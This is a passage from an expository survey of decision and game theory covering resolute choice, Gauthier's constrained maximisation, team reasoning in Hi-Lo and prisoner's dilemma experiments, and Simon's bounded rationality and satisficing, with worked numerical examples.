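Sugden finds a difficulty in this argument. Suppose Rachael adopts resolute choice because it will make her better off. On Tuesday she has the million and asks why she should drink. Her only reason for being resolute was to get the best outcome, and $1 million without nausea is better than $1 million with it. Her reason for making the resolution is now a reason to break it, and she can foresee this on Monday. Irene succeeds because what her resolutions bring her is not her reason for keeping them. Sugden calls the result a stalemate, since anyone who accepts McClennen's test cannot use the method that does best by that test.

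The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the resolute agent with two others. A naive agent takes whatever course looks best now, without asking whether she will stick to it. A sophisticated agent predicts her later choices and plans around them, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. The entry raises a related objection to the idea that a resolute agent chooses against her preferences at the later step. If her preferences already reflect everything she cares about, including her integrity, it is hard to see what this could mean. The entry suggests that defenders of resolute choice may not be thinking of the later step as a free choice. In that case, they and their opponents are describing different problems, since even Rachael would agree that Irene should lock in her decision on Monday if she could.

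### Why plans constrain later choices

The philosopher Michael Bratman gives plans a more modest role. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), he argues that people need plans because they have limited time to think and have to coordinate their activities. A woman who has decided to fly to Boston on Friday can stop comparing Boston with Chicago and work out how to get to the airport. She can turn down invitations for Friday without weighing each one, and a friend in Boston can arrange to meet her. These benefits depend on her decision being fairly stable. She should be willing to reconsider it if she learns something important, but not every time she thinks of another city.

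This gives Rachael no reason to drink. She has plenty of time to think on Tuesday, and the choice is easy. In "Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention" (1998), Bratman proposed testing harder cases by asking whether the agent would later regret having abandoned her plan. Elsewhere he gives the example of a pianist who performs every evening and knows that wine at dinner spoils his playing. The pianist plans not to drink, but when the wine arrives he briefly prefers it to a good performance. If he gives in, he will regret it later that evening, so he has reason to stick to his plan. Rachael would not regret leaving the toxin alone, because she would have both the money and her health. Bratman therefore agrees with Kavka that she should not drink the toxin, and that if she is rational and knows this, she can't form the intention to drink it.

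By the same test, the farmer would have no reason to help. She will be far away with her harvest sold, and since she cares about nothing else, she will not regret staying at home. Planning theory explains why it can be rational to resist a passing temptation, but she needs a different reason to keep her promise, such as a moral one.

### Can a good disposition lead to irrational acts?

MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines Gauthier's argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition, because people who have it can expect the highest utility they can attain in practice. Second, it is rational for someone who has the disposition to act on it. The objections about translucency concern the first step. Derek Parfit objects in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that even if the first step is sound, the second does not follow.

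Parfit discusses the theory that each person should do whatever would make her own life go best. He accepts that people who always follow it may do worse than people who don't, because others will not make agreements with them. He calls such a theory "indirectly individually self-defeating". But acquiring a disposition and acting on it are different acts, so one can be rational and the other irrational under the theory without contradiction. The farmer would be rational to turn herself into someone who keeps promises, if she could, even though she would then act irrationally when she helped her neighbour.

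Gauthier replies that if a fully rational person's dispositions to choose are rational, her choices must be rational too. Darwall calls this the Inheritance Principle. In Parfit's best-known counterexample, a robber threatens to kill a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time, so that threats no longer influence him and the robber has no reason to make them. Taking the drug is rational, but what the man says and does under its influence clearly isn't.

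One answer is that the drugged man isn't really choosing, whereas a constrained maximiser considers her options and acts for a reason. But threats provide a counterexample that this answer doesn't cover. Suppose a firm has a market to itself and earns 10. If a rival enters, the firm can share the market and earn 4, or start a price war and lose 2. Suppose also that rivals can tell how it will respond. If the firm is willing to fight, nine in ten rivals stay out, so it can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2 = 8.8 against each potential rival. If it would share and rivals therefore always enter, it can expect only 4. The firm does better by being willing to fight, but when a rival enters anyway, the threat has already failed, and carrying it out means losing 2 instead of earning 4. The Inheritance Principle implies that it is still rational for the firm to fight.

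Gauthier at first accepted this kind of conclusion, even for nuclear retaliation. In "Assure and Threaten" (1994) he changed his mind and proposed that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. The farmer passes this test because keeping her promise leaves her with 6, and she would have had nothing without the agreement. Irene passes too, because $1 million and a day of nausea are better than neither. The firm fails because it could have had 4 by never making the threat.

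These verdicts are more plausible, but they weaken the original argument. The disposition to fight benefits the agent just as the disposition to keep promises does. If that benefit doesn't make fighting rational, then the benefit of being disposed to keep promises can't by itself make keeping one rational. Gauthier needs another reason why the farmer should compare helping with what would have happened without the agreement, rather than with staying at home, which she can still do.

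Darwall traces the dispute to a deeper disagreement about how to judge acts and dispositions. Parfit starts from an aim, such as the agent's own good, and judges acts and dispositions separately by how well they serve it, so he has no reason to expect the best dispositions to produce only the best acts. Defenders of consequentialism, the view that right acts are those with the best results, similarly say that a good person may be disposed to do some wrong acts. Gauthier instead treats what an ideally rational person would choose as evidence of what it is rational to do. Darwall finds a tension in this position, because Gauthier defends the constrained disposition by arguing that it maximises the agent's utility. Parfit can then ask why utility isn't also the standard for acts. Darwall suggests avoiding this problem by following Kant and starting from the principles that an ideally self-governing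 person would act on. Whether keeping agreements pays would then no longer decide whether it is rational.

### What each view changes

Parfit can keep expected utility theory as it is if he accepts that it is sometimes "self-effacing", meaning that it implies people should believe a different theory if they can. Sugden grants that this is consistent, and that if we were certain of the theory, we might regard it as bad luck that knowing it sometimes harms us. But he thinks this harm is a further reason to doubt the theory if we already had doubts about it.

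On Gauthier's original view, an agent chooses a disposition by maximising expected utility, but each act need not maximise it. McClennen departs further from the theory by defending preferences that violate independence, so for him even the choice of a plan need not maximise expected utility. He also drops the assumption, used in money-pump arguments, that a later choice depends only on what the agent can still obtain. Expected utility theory describes an agent by her beliefs and preferences. Bratman's main change is to add intentions, which have their own standards for when to reconsider them.

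Irene can be described as maximising utility if we give her a different utility function, but Sugden denies that this fits Savage's version of the theory. Suppose she wants to carry out her past intentions more than she wants to avoid nausea. Drinking then maximises her utility. Sugden sees nothing irrational in such a desire, since on Hume's view people's ultimate wants can't be rationally criticised. If resolute people tend to do better, evolution might explain why many of us have it. The difficulty is that Irene prefers "nausea as a result of keeping a resolution" to "no nausea as a result of breaking one", and these descriptions refer to the choice she faces. As with the mother who wanted to toss a coin for the treat, Savage's method would then require Irene to rank impossible acts. A theorist who wants to describe Irene as a maximiser therefore needs a version of the theory that allows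 such outcomes.

Gauthier later moved further from the standard theory. In a 2013 article in the journal *Ethics*, he replaced constrained maximisation with what he called Pareto optimisation. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. The outcome in which both farmers stay at home is not Pareto-optimal, because each could have had 6.

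## Can it be rational to ask what we should do?

Gauthier's later proposal gives both farmers one set of directions, which each should follow on the assumption that the other will too. Karpus and Gold (2016), in *Team Reasoning*, point out that this closely resembles a theory economists had developed from the 1990s, in which a person asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?". The case for that theory is clearest in a game where nobody gains by cheating.

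### A game with an obvious answer

In the Hi-Lo game, two players who can't communicate each choose High or Low.

| | B chooses High | B chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A chooses Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two footballers are in this position if one can pass left or right, the other can run left or right, and the shot is easier from the left. Almost everyone who plays the game chooses High, but game theory doesn't imply that they should.

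Let p be A's probability that B will choose High. For A, High has an expected utility of 2p and Low has 1 − p, so he should choose High if p is above one third. To work out p, he has to consider B's reasoning. She will choose High if she thinks there is more than a one in three chance that he will, which depends on what she thinks he expects of her, and so on. Any reason either of them finds to choose High assumes that the other already has one. The same premises also allow both to choose Low, because if each is certain that the other will choose Low, then Low is the best reply and both beliefs are correct.

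Colman calls this "a startling failure of game theory". Maximisers need some assumption about what the other players will do, and Hi-Lo shows that common knowledge of rationality doesn't always provide one. The same problem arises when two people win a prize if they both say "heads" or both say "tails". In Thomas Schelling's informal experiments, 86% chose heads, which gives two people about a three in four chance of matching. Heads comes to mind first, but as Margaret Gilbert argued, that gives a maximiser no reason to choose it unless she has reason to think the other player will.

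Colman uses a modified game to argue against choosing High merely because it offers a chance of 2, while Low offers only a chance of 1 and either may bring nothing. Suppose B gets 3 instead of nothing when she chooses Low and A chooses High. Low is now better for her whatever A does, so A should expect her to choose Low and do the same. But his own payoffs haven't changed, so by the same argument he should still choose High, and he would get nothing.

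A might instead reason that, since he has no idea what B will do, he should give each of her choices a probability of one half. High is then worth 1 to him and Low 0.5. But B can follow any argument that A can. If this one were sound, she would foresee that he will choose High and would certainly choose it herself, so one half would be the wrong probability. Real people may well reason this way, and it would lead them to High. Colman objects that perfectly rational players can't, because they would know that the assumption of equal probabilities was false.

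John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten dealt with the problem by adding a principle, payoff dominance. If one equilibrium is better for every player than all the others, rational players choose it. This gives the right answer in Hi-Lo, but Gold (2014) notes in *Team reasoning and cooperation* that it is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from each player's rationality. It also doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium.

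### Why caring about the other player doesn't help

Social preferences can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a different game. In *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008) give an example in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Suppose each player weights her own payoff at 60% and her partner's at 40%. If her partner cooperates, she values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 2.8. If he defects, she values cooperating at 2.2 and defecting at 2, so she should cooperate either way.

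The same weights don't change Hi-Lo. If both choose High, she values the result at 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2, as before, and her values for the other results don't change either. If she cares about the total instead, every payoff doubles and she faces another Hi-Lo game. Fehr and Schmidt's formula makes no difference, because neither player is ever ahead. The players' interests already coincide, so making them care more about each other can't help them choose between the equilibria.

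### Doing one's part

Sugden and the economist Michael Bacharach concluded that the problem is how game theory gets from preferences to choices. Someone who uses team reasoning works out which combination of actions would be best for the group and then does their own part in it. In Hi-Lo, A compares the four combinations, sees that both choosing High is best for the two of them, and chooses High without first asking what B will do. This method gives an answer only when a single combination is best, so players can't use it to choose between heads and tails on payoffs alone.

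Gold explains that reasoning about means to an end presupposes an agent whose end it is. In standard game theory that agent is a single person, while Sugden and Bacharach allow it to be a group. They don't suppose that the group has a mind of its own, since each member does the reasoning for herself.

The theory also has to specify what is best for a group. If one outcome is better for everyone than another, the group presumably prefers it, but this doesn't settle cases where some gain and others lose. Bacharach and others have used the average payoff as an example of what a group might maximize. Karpus and Gold show that this can require one member to let another exploit him. Suppose two people would get 2 each by cooperating and 1 each by defecting, and that if only the first defects, he gets 5 and his partner gets nothing. The average is highest, at 2.5, when only the first defects, so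 the team's plan would require his partner to cooperate and get nothing. Averaging also requires us to compare two people's utilities, which expected utility theory doesn't provide for.

Sugden thinks of team reasoning as cooperation for mutual advantage. Each member must get more than she could guarantee alone, and the result must require everyone's participation. This protects the exploited partner, but it doesn't single out High, because both choosing Low also gives each player more than zero, which is all she can guarantee alone. So Sugden needs each player to have some further reason to believe that the others will aim for High.

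### When people think as a team

For Bacharach, whether someone team-reasons depends on how she frames the situation, meaning the concepts she uses to think about it. Karpus and Gold compare this to the drawing that can look like a goblet or like two faces, but not both at once. A player sees a problem for "me" or a problem for "us", and she doesn't choose which. Bacharach thought that people are more likely to see a problem for "us" when an equilibrium is worse for everyone than some other outcome, as in Hi-Lo and the prisoner's dilemma. Belonging to the same social group or meeting face to face can also help. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, a player may notice that her partner could double-cross her, which makes the "us" frame less likely.

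Sugden agrees that a person must first see the problem as one for the team. But in his account, the person then decides whether to endorse this way of reasoning, and she acts on it only if she has reason to believe that the other members identify with the group and will act on it too. She might get this assurance from a public commitment or from long experience of how people behave.

Such assurance matters less in Hi-Lo than it may seem. If A has seen people choose High many times, an ordinary maximiser would choose it too, since he needs only a probability above one third that the other player will choose High. In the prisoner's dilemma, evidence that her partner will cooperate gives Sugden's team reasoner the assurance she needs to cooperate, but it only makes a maximiser more confident that defecting will get him the highest payoff.

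### A prisoner's dilemma with an uncertain partner

Bacharach's team reasoners don't wait for assurance. Let ω be the probability that any given player sees the game as a problem for "us". Anyone who doesn't will defect. Those who do are assumed to know ω, and they ask which plan would be best for the group, given that some members may not carry it out. If u(CC) is the group's utility when both cooperate, u(CD) when only one does, and u(DD) when neither does, a plan for both to cooperate has an expected value of

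ω²u(CC) + 2ω(1 − ω)u(CD) + (1 − ω)²u(DD)

A plan for both to defect is worth u(DD).

Take the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and suppose that the group judges an outcome by what its worse-off member gets. Then u(CC) is 3, u(CD) is 0 and u(DD) is 1. If ω is the proportion of people who reason as a team, the plan to cooperate is worth 3ω² + (1 − ω)². This is at least 1, the value of defecting, when ω is ½ or more. Team reasoners should therefore cooperate if three quarters of people reason as a team, since the plan is then worth 1.75, but defect if only a quarter do, since it is then worth 0.75.

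If the group uses the average payoff instead, u(CD) rises to 2.5. One person cooperating alone is then better for the group than mutual defection, so a team reasoner should cooperate even if she is nearly certain that her partner will defect. Bacharach accepted that a group's goal might require such sacrifices, and thought identifying with a group could explain why members of nationalist movements are prepared to die for the cause. Sugden rejects both the sacrifice and the risk. His team reasoner, like Gauthier's constrained maximiser, cooperates only with people she expects to do the same.

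Bacharach's calculation offers an explanation of why some people cooperate and others defect in a game played once, and why people on each side often find their own answer obvious. It keeps the mathematics of expected utility but applies it to the group's utility instead of the individual's. Gold points out that Sugden's version doesn't maximise expected utility when players are uncertain of one another.

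### Team reasoning against levels of thinking

The popularity of High is weak evidence for team reasoning, because other theories predict it too. The main rival in experiments is cognitive hierarchy theory, which assumes that people reason as individuals but only for a few steps. A level-0 player picks at random, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, and a level-2 player chooses the best reply to level 1. In Hi-Lo, a level-1 player chooses High using the argument from equal probabilities that Colman rejected. That argument may describe how people think even if it can't justify their choice.

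To separate the theories, Nicholas Bardsley, Sugden and colleagues used games in which two people had to pick the same option to win anything. Karpus and Gold describe one with four options, three worth 10 to each player and one worth 9. Only the payoffs distinguish the options. A level-1 player, who assumes the other player picks at random, should avoid the 9, because it brings 2.25 on average and each 10 brings 2.5. A team reasoner would notice that two people who both aim for a 10 will match only a third of the time, for an average of about 3.3, whereas they are sure of 9 if they both pick the one option that is unique.

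The results, published in 2010, favoured team reasoning in Amsterdam and cognitive hierarchy theory in Nottingham. The researchers suspected that the difference came from word tasks that participants did in the same session. The Amsterdam tasks involved finding the odd one out, while the Nottingham tasks left more room for picking favourites. If the researchers were right, it is easy to change how people reason about such games, which fits Bacharach's idea of frames but makes it hard to predict what anyone will do.

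Marco Faillo, Alessandra Smerilli and Sugden ran a similar test in 2013 with three slices of a pie. In each of their 11 games, they treated the third slice as the team's choice because it was the odd one out. The table shows the two players' payoffs in five of the games.

| First slice | Second slice | Third slice | Chose the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 10 | 10, 9 | 9, 9 | 74% |
| 9, 10 | 10, 9 | 9, 8 | 4% |
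| 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 11, 11 | 96% |
| 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 9, 9 | 18% |
| 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 11, 9 | 30% |

The top row is good evidence against cognitive hierarchy theory, which predicts that level-1 players will choose the slice that pays them 10. Disliking inequality wouldn't change that prediction under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, since 10 − β is more than 9 for any β below 1. But in the fourth row, most people chose a slice that paid 10, with at best an even chance of matching, when they could have been sure of 9. Each theory fits 7 of the 11 games.

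Team reasoning can fit ten of the games if the team first discards any outcome that is worse for everyone and then looks for the odd one out. Karpus and Gold offered this reading after the results were in, so it needs testing in a new experiment.

### Giving up a pound

Colman and colleagues tested team reasoning in games more like the prisoner's dilemma. Their 81 participants, mostly students, played five games for real money. Each game had three options and a single equilibrium, which paid each player £6 to £8. Each player would get £1 or £2 more if both chose another option, here called the team option. The last column of the table gives the best reply to a partner who picks at random.

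| | Team option | Equilibrium option | Third option | Level-1 choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Game 1** | 53% | 15% | 32% | Third |
| **Game 2** | 57% | 40% | 4% | Equilibrium |
| **Game 3** | 56% | 5% | 40% | Team or third |
| **Game 4** | 86% | 7% | 6% | Team |
| **Game 5** | 54% | 46% | 0% | Equilibrium |

The team option was the most popular in every game, though in games 2 and 5 its lead over the equilibrium option could be due to chance. In each game, more than three quarters of those who chose it expected their partner to choose it too. These players could have expected to gain £1 by switching, so they weren't maximising their own money.

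They may not have been team-reasoning either. Switching would have cost a partner who chose the team option £2 or £3, and anyone with a β above one third in Fehr and Schmidt's formula would give up £1 to avoid that. Unlike Hi-Lo, these games therefore can't separate team reasoning from social preferences. People may also expect others to choose as they do, whatever their own reason for choosing.

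Levels of thinking seem to account for part of the pattern. According to Karpus and Gold, Sugden suggested in 2008 that a population of 50% team reasoners, 40% level-1 players and 10% level-0 players would produce results of this kind. It would choose the team option about 53% of the time in games 1, 2 and 5 and 93% of the time in game 4, which is close to the observed results. On this explanation, the figure is higher in game 4 because level-1 players choose the same option as team reasoners there. The explanation still assumes that half the players reason as a team.

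The same participants also divided money between themselves and a partner in situations described by a story. When the story was about collecting for charity, 59% chose the division with the largest total (the team choice) and 35% chose the one that gave them the most (the selfish choice). When it was about a prize draw, the figures were 23% and 54%. In both stories, the selfish choice gained a player £1 compared with the team choice, but it cost the partner £2 in the charity story and £4 in the prize draw. People were more selfish when it cost their partner more, which preferences over the payoffs alone can't easily explain. A change of frame could explain it, though people may also have inferred from the story which norm applied.

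Later evidence is mixed. A 2014 experiment by Colman and others used more complicated games, in which many choices could have been random or best replies to a random partner. That same year, Bardsley and Aljaz Ule found support for team reasoning in a coordination game where players could lose money. *Testing team reasoning* reports that identifying with a group is related to successful coordination, as Bacharach's theory predicts.

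### Can reason require it?

Even if people do think as a team, it doesn't follow that they ought to, and Bacharach and Sugden don't claim that rationality requires it. In their view, we can use reason to find the best means to an agent's goals, but not to determine whether the agent should be one person or a group. So someone who cooperates as a member of a team and someone who defects as an individual may both be reasoning correctly.

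The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that a person should act as part of whichever unit best achieves her own goals. This works well in Hi-Lo, where two people who think as a team both get the result they most want, but less well in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player's own goals are best served if her partner thinks as a team and she doesn't. Karpus and Gold also ask why personal goals should have priority once we accept that a group can be an agent. Bardsley objects that someone who asks whether to think as "I" or as "we" is already thinking as "I". Gauthier faces the same problem, and Karpus and Gold find no argument in his 2013 article that following the joint directions is rational.

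Kant offers a different route to cooperation. He held that a rational person acts only on principles that everyone could follow. Sugden observes that a person can want everyone to defect in prisoner's dilemmas without logical inconsistency. But if a player had to choose one rule for everybody and went by her own preferences, she would choose cooperation. This gives her a reason to cooperate whether or not her partner does, whereas Sugden's team reasoner would first want to know that her partner will cooperate.

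A defender of standard game theory can object that anyone who cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma could have gained more by defecting, as *Theories of team agency* (2007) acknowledges. The objection doesn't apply to someone who chooses High, because she gives up nothing by doing her part when her partner does his. Her choice is consistent with standard theory, but the theory can't explain why it is the obvious one.

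## How should an agent choose when it cannot work out the best option?

Every chess position has a best move, but usually nobody can work out which it is, whereas in Hi-Lo everyone can see the best result and the difficulty is to justify aiming for it. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon estimated that from a typical middle-game chess position, eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ sequences of play. He found that he could analyse such a position by examining fewer than 100 of these sequences.

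### Judging agents by what they can do

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon argued that there was no evidence that people facing a complex choice could do the calculations needed to maximise expected utility. He proposed an approach, known as bounded rationality, that defines rational behaviour by what an agent can do with the information and computing power it has. Economists already treated a person's income as a limit on her options, and Simon wanted them to treat her memory and speed of thought the same way.

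Simon's objection differs from Allais's, because Simon's agent might accept every axiom and still be unable to follow them all.

In a second paper, in 1956, Simon looked at the agent's surroundings. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts them among the most important factors in Simon's theory. Simon imagined an animal that wanders at random until it sees food and then goes to it. Suppose one place in 10,000 has food, the animal sees 1,000 new places with each move, and it can make 100 moves between meals. It will fail to find food in time less than once in 20,000 attempts. Food is common enough that the animal can rely on this simple method without comparing routes or calculating probabilities.

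In *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), Simon distinguished two meanings of "rational". A choice is substantively rational if it is the right one for the agent's goals and circumstances, however she arrived at it. If she wants the cheapest diet that meets certain nutritional requirements, the prices and nutritional content of the foods determine which diet is rational. A choice is procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. Economists had mostly studied the first kind and psychologists the second.

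The difference matters when the right answer is hard to find. A driver who has to visit 20 towns and return home has about 1.2 billion billion possible routes. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need almost 39 years. Much faster methods exist, and some of them find a route that is short but not necessarily the shortest. Simon thought that a theory of rationality for such problems should compare these methods, because telling the driver to take the shortest route is useless if she has no way to find it.

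### Stopping at "good enough"

Simon's best-known method is satisficing, which means searching until an option meets a set standard and then taking it. He called the standard an aspiration level. In one of his examples, a man selling his house decides that $15,000 is an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it.

The seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, so one could object that he shouldn't treat both prices as simply satisfactory. Simon replies that the two offers may not arrive together. If the seller has to accept or refuse $16,000 before he hears the next offer, he needs a rule for when to stop waiting, and an acceptance price is such a rule.

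The agent can change her aspiration level during the search, raising it if satisfactory options are easy to find and lowering it if they are hard to find. She may also look for options she hadn't considered. When Simon gave friends and students a problem in which one option could bring either a large profit or ruin, they tried to invent safer alternatives instead of choosing from his list. Savage's cook does something similar if she thinks of breaking the egg into a saucer.

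Satisficing also works without a complete ranking. Someone looking for a job may care about salary, climate and pleasant work without knowing how much of one she would give up for another. She can set a minimum for each and take the first job that meets all three. If several jobs do, her choice depends on which she finds first.

### What an optimal searcher has to know

In some problems, we can calculate the best aspiration level. Suppose offers arrive one at a time, each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and seeing each one costs 0.02. The textbook chapter *Applications. Markov Models* shows that a searcher who wants the highest average result after costs should take the first offer that reaches a fixed value, v.

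To find v, suppose she has an offer of exactly v. The next offer has a chance of 1 − v of being better, and if it is better, it will be better by (1 − v)/2 on average. Looking once more therefore gains her (1 − v)²/2 on average. At the best stopping point, this equals the cost:

(1 − v)²/2 = 0.02

So 1 − v is 0.2, and v is 0.8. If her offer is 0.8, another look has a 20% chance of improving on it by an average of 0.1, so the expected gain is 0.02, exactly the cost of looking. The same rule is best whether or not she can go back to an offer she has refused.

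The table shows how other standards would do.

| Takes the first offer of at least | Average number of offers seen | Average offer taken | Average result after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| **0.6** | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| **0.8** | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| **0.9** | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| **0.98** | 50 | 0.99 | −0.01 |

A satisficer who happened to set her aspiration level at 0.8 would behave exactly like the optimal searcher. If she set it at 0.6 or 0.9, she would lose only 0.05, but at 0.98 the search would cost her more than the offer was worth.

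The optimal searcher needs to know how the offers are distributed and to measure the cost of searching on the same scale as the offers. Simon showed that if the distribution can change from day to day, the house seller needs almost complete information about the offers he might receive on every later day. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, extended the theory to sources that differ from one another. The best strategy is still a simple rule with an acceptance price for each source, but the searcher must know each source's distribution.

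Simon's seller has none of this information. He starts with a high price and adjusts it as he watches the offers, until he receives one he accepts. Suppose a searcher starts at 0.9 and lowers her standard by 0.05 after each offer she refuses. If offers range from 0 to 1, she averages about 0.77 after costs, close to the best possible 0.80. If they range only from 0 to 0.5, she averages about 0.16, while someone who knew the range could average 0.36. But if she wrongly believed that offers went up to 1 and held out for 0.8, she would never accept one and would keep paying search costs forever.

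A maximiser's aspiration level can also fall during a search. Rothschild (1974), in *Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown*, calls it absurd to suppose that shoppers know the distribution of prices they face. He describes a shopper who starts with probabilities for the possible distributions and updates them after each price she sees. As she searches without success, she generally becomes willing to accept more prices.

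Under her best rule, she may also accept a high price but reject a lower one, which Simon's agent would never do. Suppose she thinks that either every shop charges $30 or most charge $10 and a few charge $20. If the first shop charges $30, she should buy, because she won't find anything cheaper. If it charges $20, she should leave, because the next shop probably charges $10. Rothschild notes that a computer could in principle calculate the optimal strategy in his model, but a shopper who has to calculate it herself faces a harder problem than the one she started with.

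### Deciding how long to think

Thinking takes effort, as searching for more options does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes an example from Savage, in which someone has to bet on a remote digit of π. Expected utility theory requires her to know the digit, since it follows from things she already knows. But working it out might take more effort than the prize is worth. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the effort of thinking, and suspected that trying to do so would lead to paradox.

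Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, illustrates the difficulty with the example of a person deciding how much to save for retirement this year. She could apply a rule of thumb, such as saving a tenth of her income, or spend a weekend on a spreadsheet. To pick the better method, she has to estimate how much the spreadsheet would improve her decision and what her weekend is worth. She could make that estimate quickly or carefully, so she has to choose a method for that too, and so on without end. In everyday life people do stop somewhere, and Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, describes the problem as explaining what makes it rational to stop.

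The saver can't assume that the later decisions hardly matter, because she doesn't know how much she could gain from them. If she knew that the spreadsheet could improve her savings plan by at most $200, she would know that deciding whether to use it can't be worth more than that, and that she should not spend long on it. But finding out that figure is part of the work she is trying to avoid.

Some theorists follow the regress to its end instead. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, shows that continuing the regress through infinitely many levels and beyond gives a model of how the agent sees all her options, including every way of thinking further. In that model she takes the option that seems best to her. Another approach is to look for a level beyond which more deliberation about methods would always lead to the same act. Thorstad credits Philippe Mongin with a result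 of this kind, although in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* Mongin also discusses the regress as a possible reason to doubt that optimising is always rational. These models show that the problem can have a consistent solution. But as Thorstad points out, people with limited minds don't deal with endless chains of decisions, so it isn't clear that the models describe their situation.

Simon's agent avoids part of the regress because she stops when an option is good enough, without estimating whether more information would be worth the effort of getting it. But she still needs a reason to use this method rather than another. Feeney (2001), in *Simple heuristics*, makes this objection to psychologists who recommend simple rules as a way out of the regress. He argues that in certain cases their rules lead to an endless series of decisions about how best to decide.

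The best reply is that a person can use a method without having decided to use it. A chess player stops analysing at a certain point because years of play have taught her to. We can still ask whether her habits are good, but she doesn't have to answer that before every move.

### Choosing a way of thinking

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed this idea in "Resource-rational analysis" (2020). In their view, a person is rational if she uses the best way of thinking available to a mind like hers. If h is one of the methods her mind can carry out, the best method is the one with the highest value of

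expected utility of what h leads her to do − expected cost of using h

Expected utility theory can be applied to methods of choosing instead of to acts. The theorist calculates which method has the highest expected utility. The agent may have acquired her method through evolution or learning, so she doesn't have to solve the regress of deciding how to decide.

In 2014 Edward Vul and colleagues used this approach to ask how many possibilities a person should imagine before she chooses. Suppose a driver can take the motorway or a back road, and her experience implies a 70% chance that the motorway is faster today. She can't recall this number directly. She can only imagine possible mornings one at a time, each with a 70% chance that the motorway is faster. She imagines an odd number of mornings and takes the road that is faster in most of them.

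If she imagines one morning, she takes the motorway with probability 0.7 and the back road with probability 0.3. Her chance of taking the faster road is therefore 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The table gives the results for larger numbers of imagined mornings, with the faster road worth 1 and the slower road worth 0.

| Mornings imagined | Chance of taking the faster road | Result if each costs 0.02 | Result if each costs 0.01 |
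|---|---|---|---|
| **0 (toss a coin)** | 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| **1** | 58% | 0.560 | 0.570 |
| **3** | 61% | 0.554 | 0.584 |
| **5** | 63% | 0.535 | 0.585 |
| **11** | 67% | 0.449 | 0.559 |

Imagining one morning gives her a 58% chance of choosing correctly, compared with 50% for tossing a coin and at most 70% however many mornings she imagines. She should stop at one if the time each takes is worth 0.02 to her, and imagine five if it is worth 0.01. Vul and colleagues concluded that when thinking takes time, people often do best by making many quick decisions from very few samples.

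This might explain a puzzle that Simon mentions. Experimenters show people a random sequence of 70% X's and 30% O's, and pay them for each symbol they predict correctly. Always predicting X would make them right 70% of the time, but almost nobody does this. Most people predict X about 70% of the time and are right about 58% of the time, as they would be if they imagined one possible symbol before each guess and predicted that symbol.

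But always predicting X would be easier and more accurate than imagining samples. The sampling explanation therefore works only if people don't think of this rule, or if they reject it because they think the sequence has a pattern. Simon favoured the second possibility. To explain the guesses by the effort of thinking, a theorist has to assume which methods people have available.

Critics object that such assumptions can make any behaviour look rational. If the driver imagines one morning, a theorist can say that each one lowers her utility by 0.02, and if she imagines five, that each lowers it by 0.01. As with new motives in the utility function, theorists should answer this by fixing the number before looking at the behaviour. Suppose the number is 0.02 and the value of the faster road to her rises from 1 to 2. She should then switch from one imagined morning to five, because the loss from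 each is now half as large relative to what is at stake. If she doesn't, the theory is wrong about her. Lieder and Griffiths also want theorists to base the limits they assume on what psychologists already know about the mind, and to revise the model when its predictions fail.

Oprea's test with higher stakes is a rough example. If people misvalue lotteries because working out the value takes effort, they should make smaller errors when more money is at stake. The participants with higher stakes did make smaller errors, but they were a different group from those with lower stakes, so the stakes may not have been the reason. A better test would measure how much effort thinking takes people in one task and use that to predict the same people's errors in another.

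Without some assumption about how people make mistakes, we can't infer what they want from what they do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve this problem. Someone's choices may fit the absurd theory that she always aims for what she wants least as well as they fit a sensible one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using resource rationality to narrow down the possible explanations.

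### Players who cannot count to the last round

Limits on thinking can also help people cooperate. In 1985 Abraham Neyman showed that two maximisers with limited memories can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times, despite backward induction, even if they know everything about the game.

Neyman's players choose simple machines to play for them. A machine has a fixed number of states. Each state specifies a move and, for each move the opponent could make, the state that comes next. Grim trigger needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

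Suppose A and B play ten rounds with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and B's machine uses grim trigger. A would like to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. While both cooperate, her machine gets the same input every round, so it can keep count only by moving to a new state each time. It therefore needs ten states, nine for cooperating and one for defecting. With only nine, the latest it can start defecting is the ninth round. A would then get 5 + 1 in the last two rounds, which is no better than the 3 + 3 she gets by cooperating. Defecting any earlier would leave her worse off. If both machines have at least two states and at most nine, grim trigger is therefore an equilibrium, and both players cooperate in all ten rounds.

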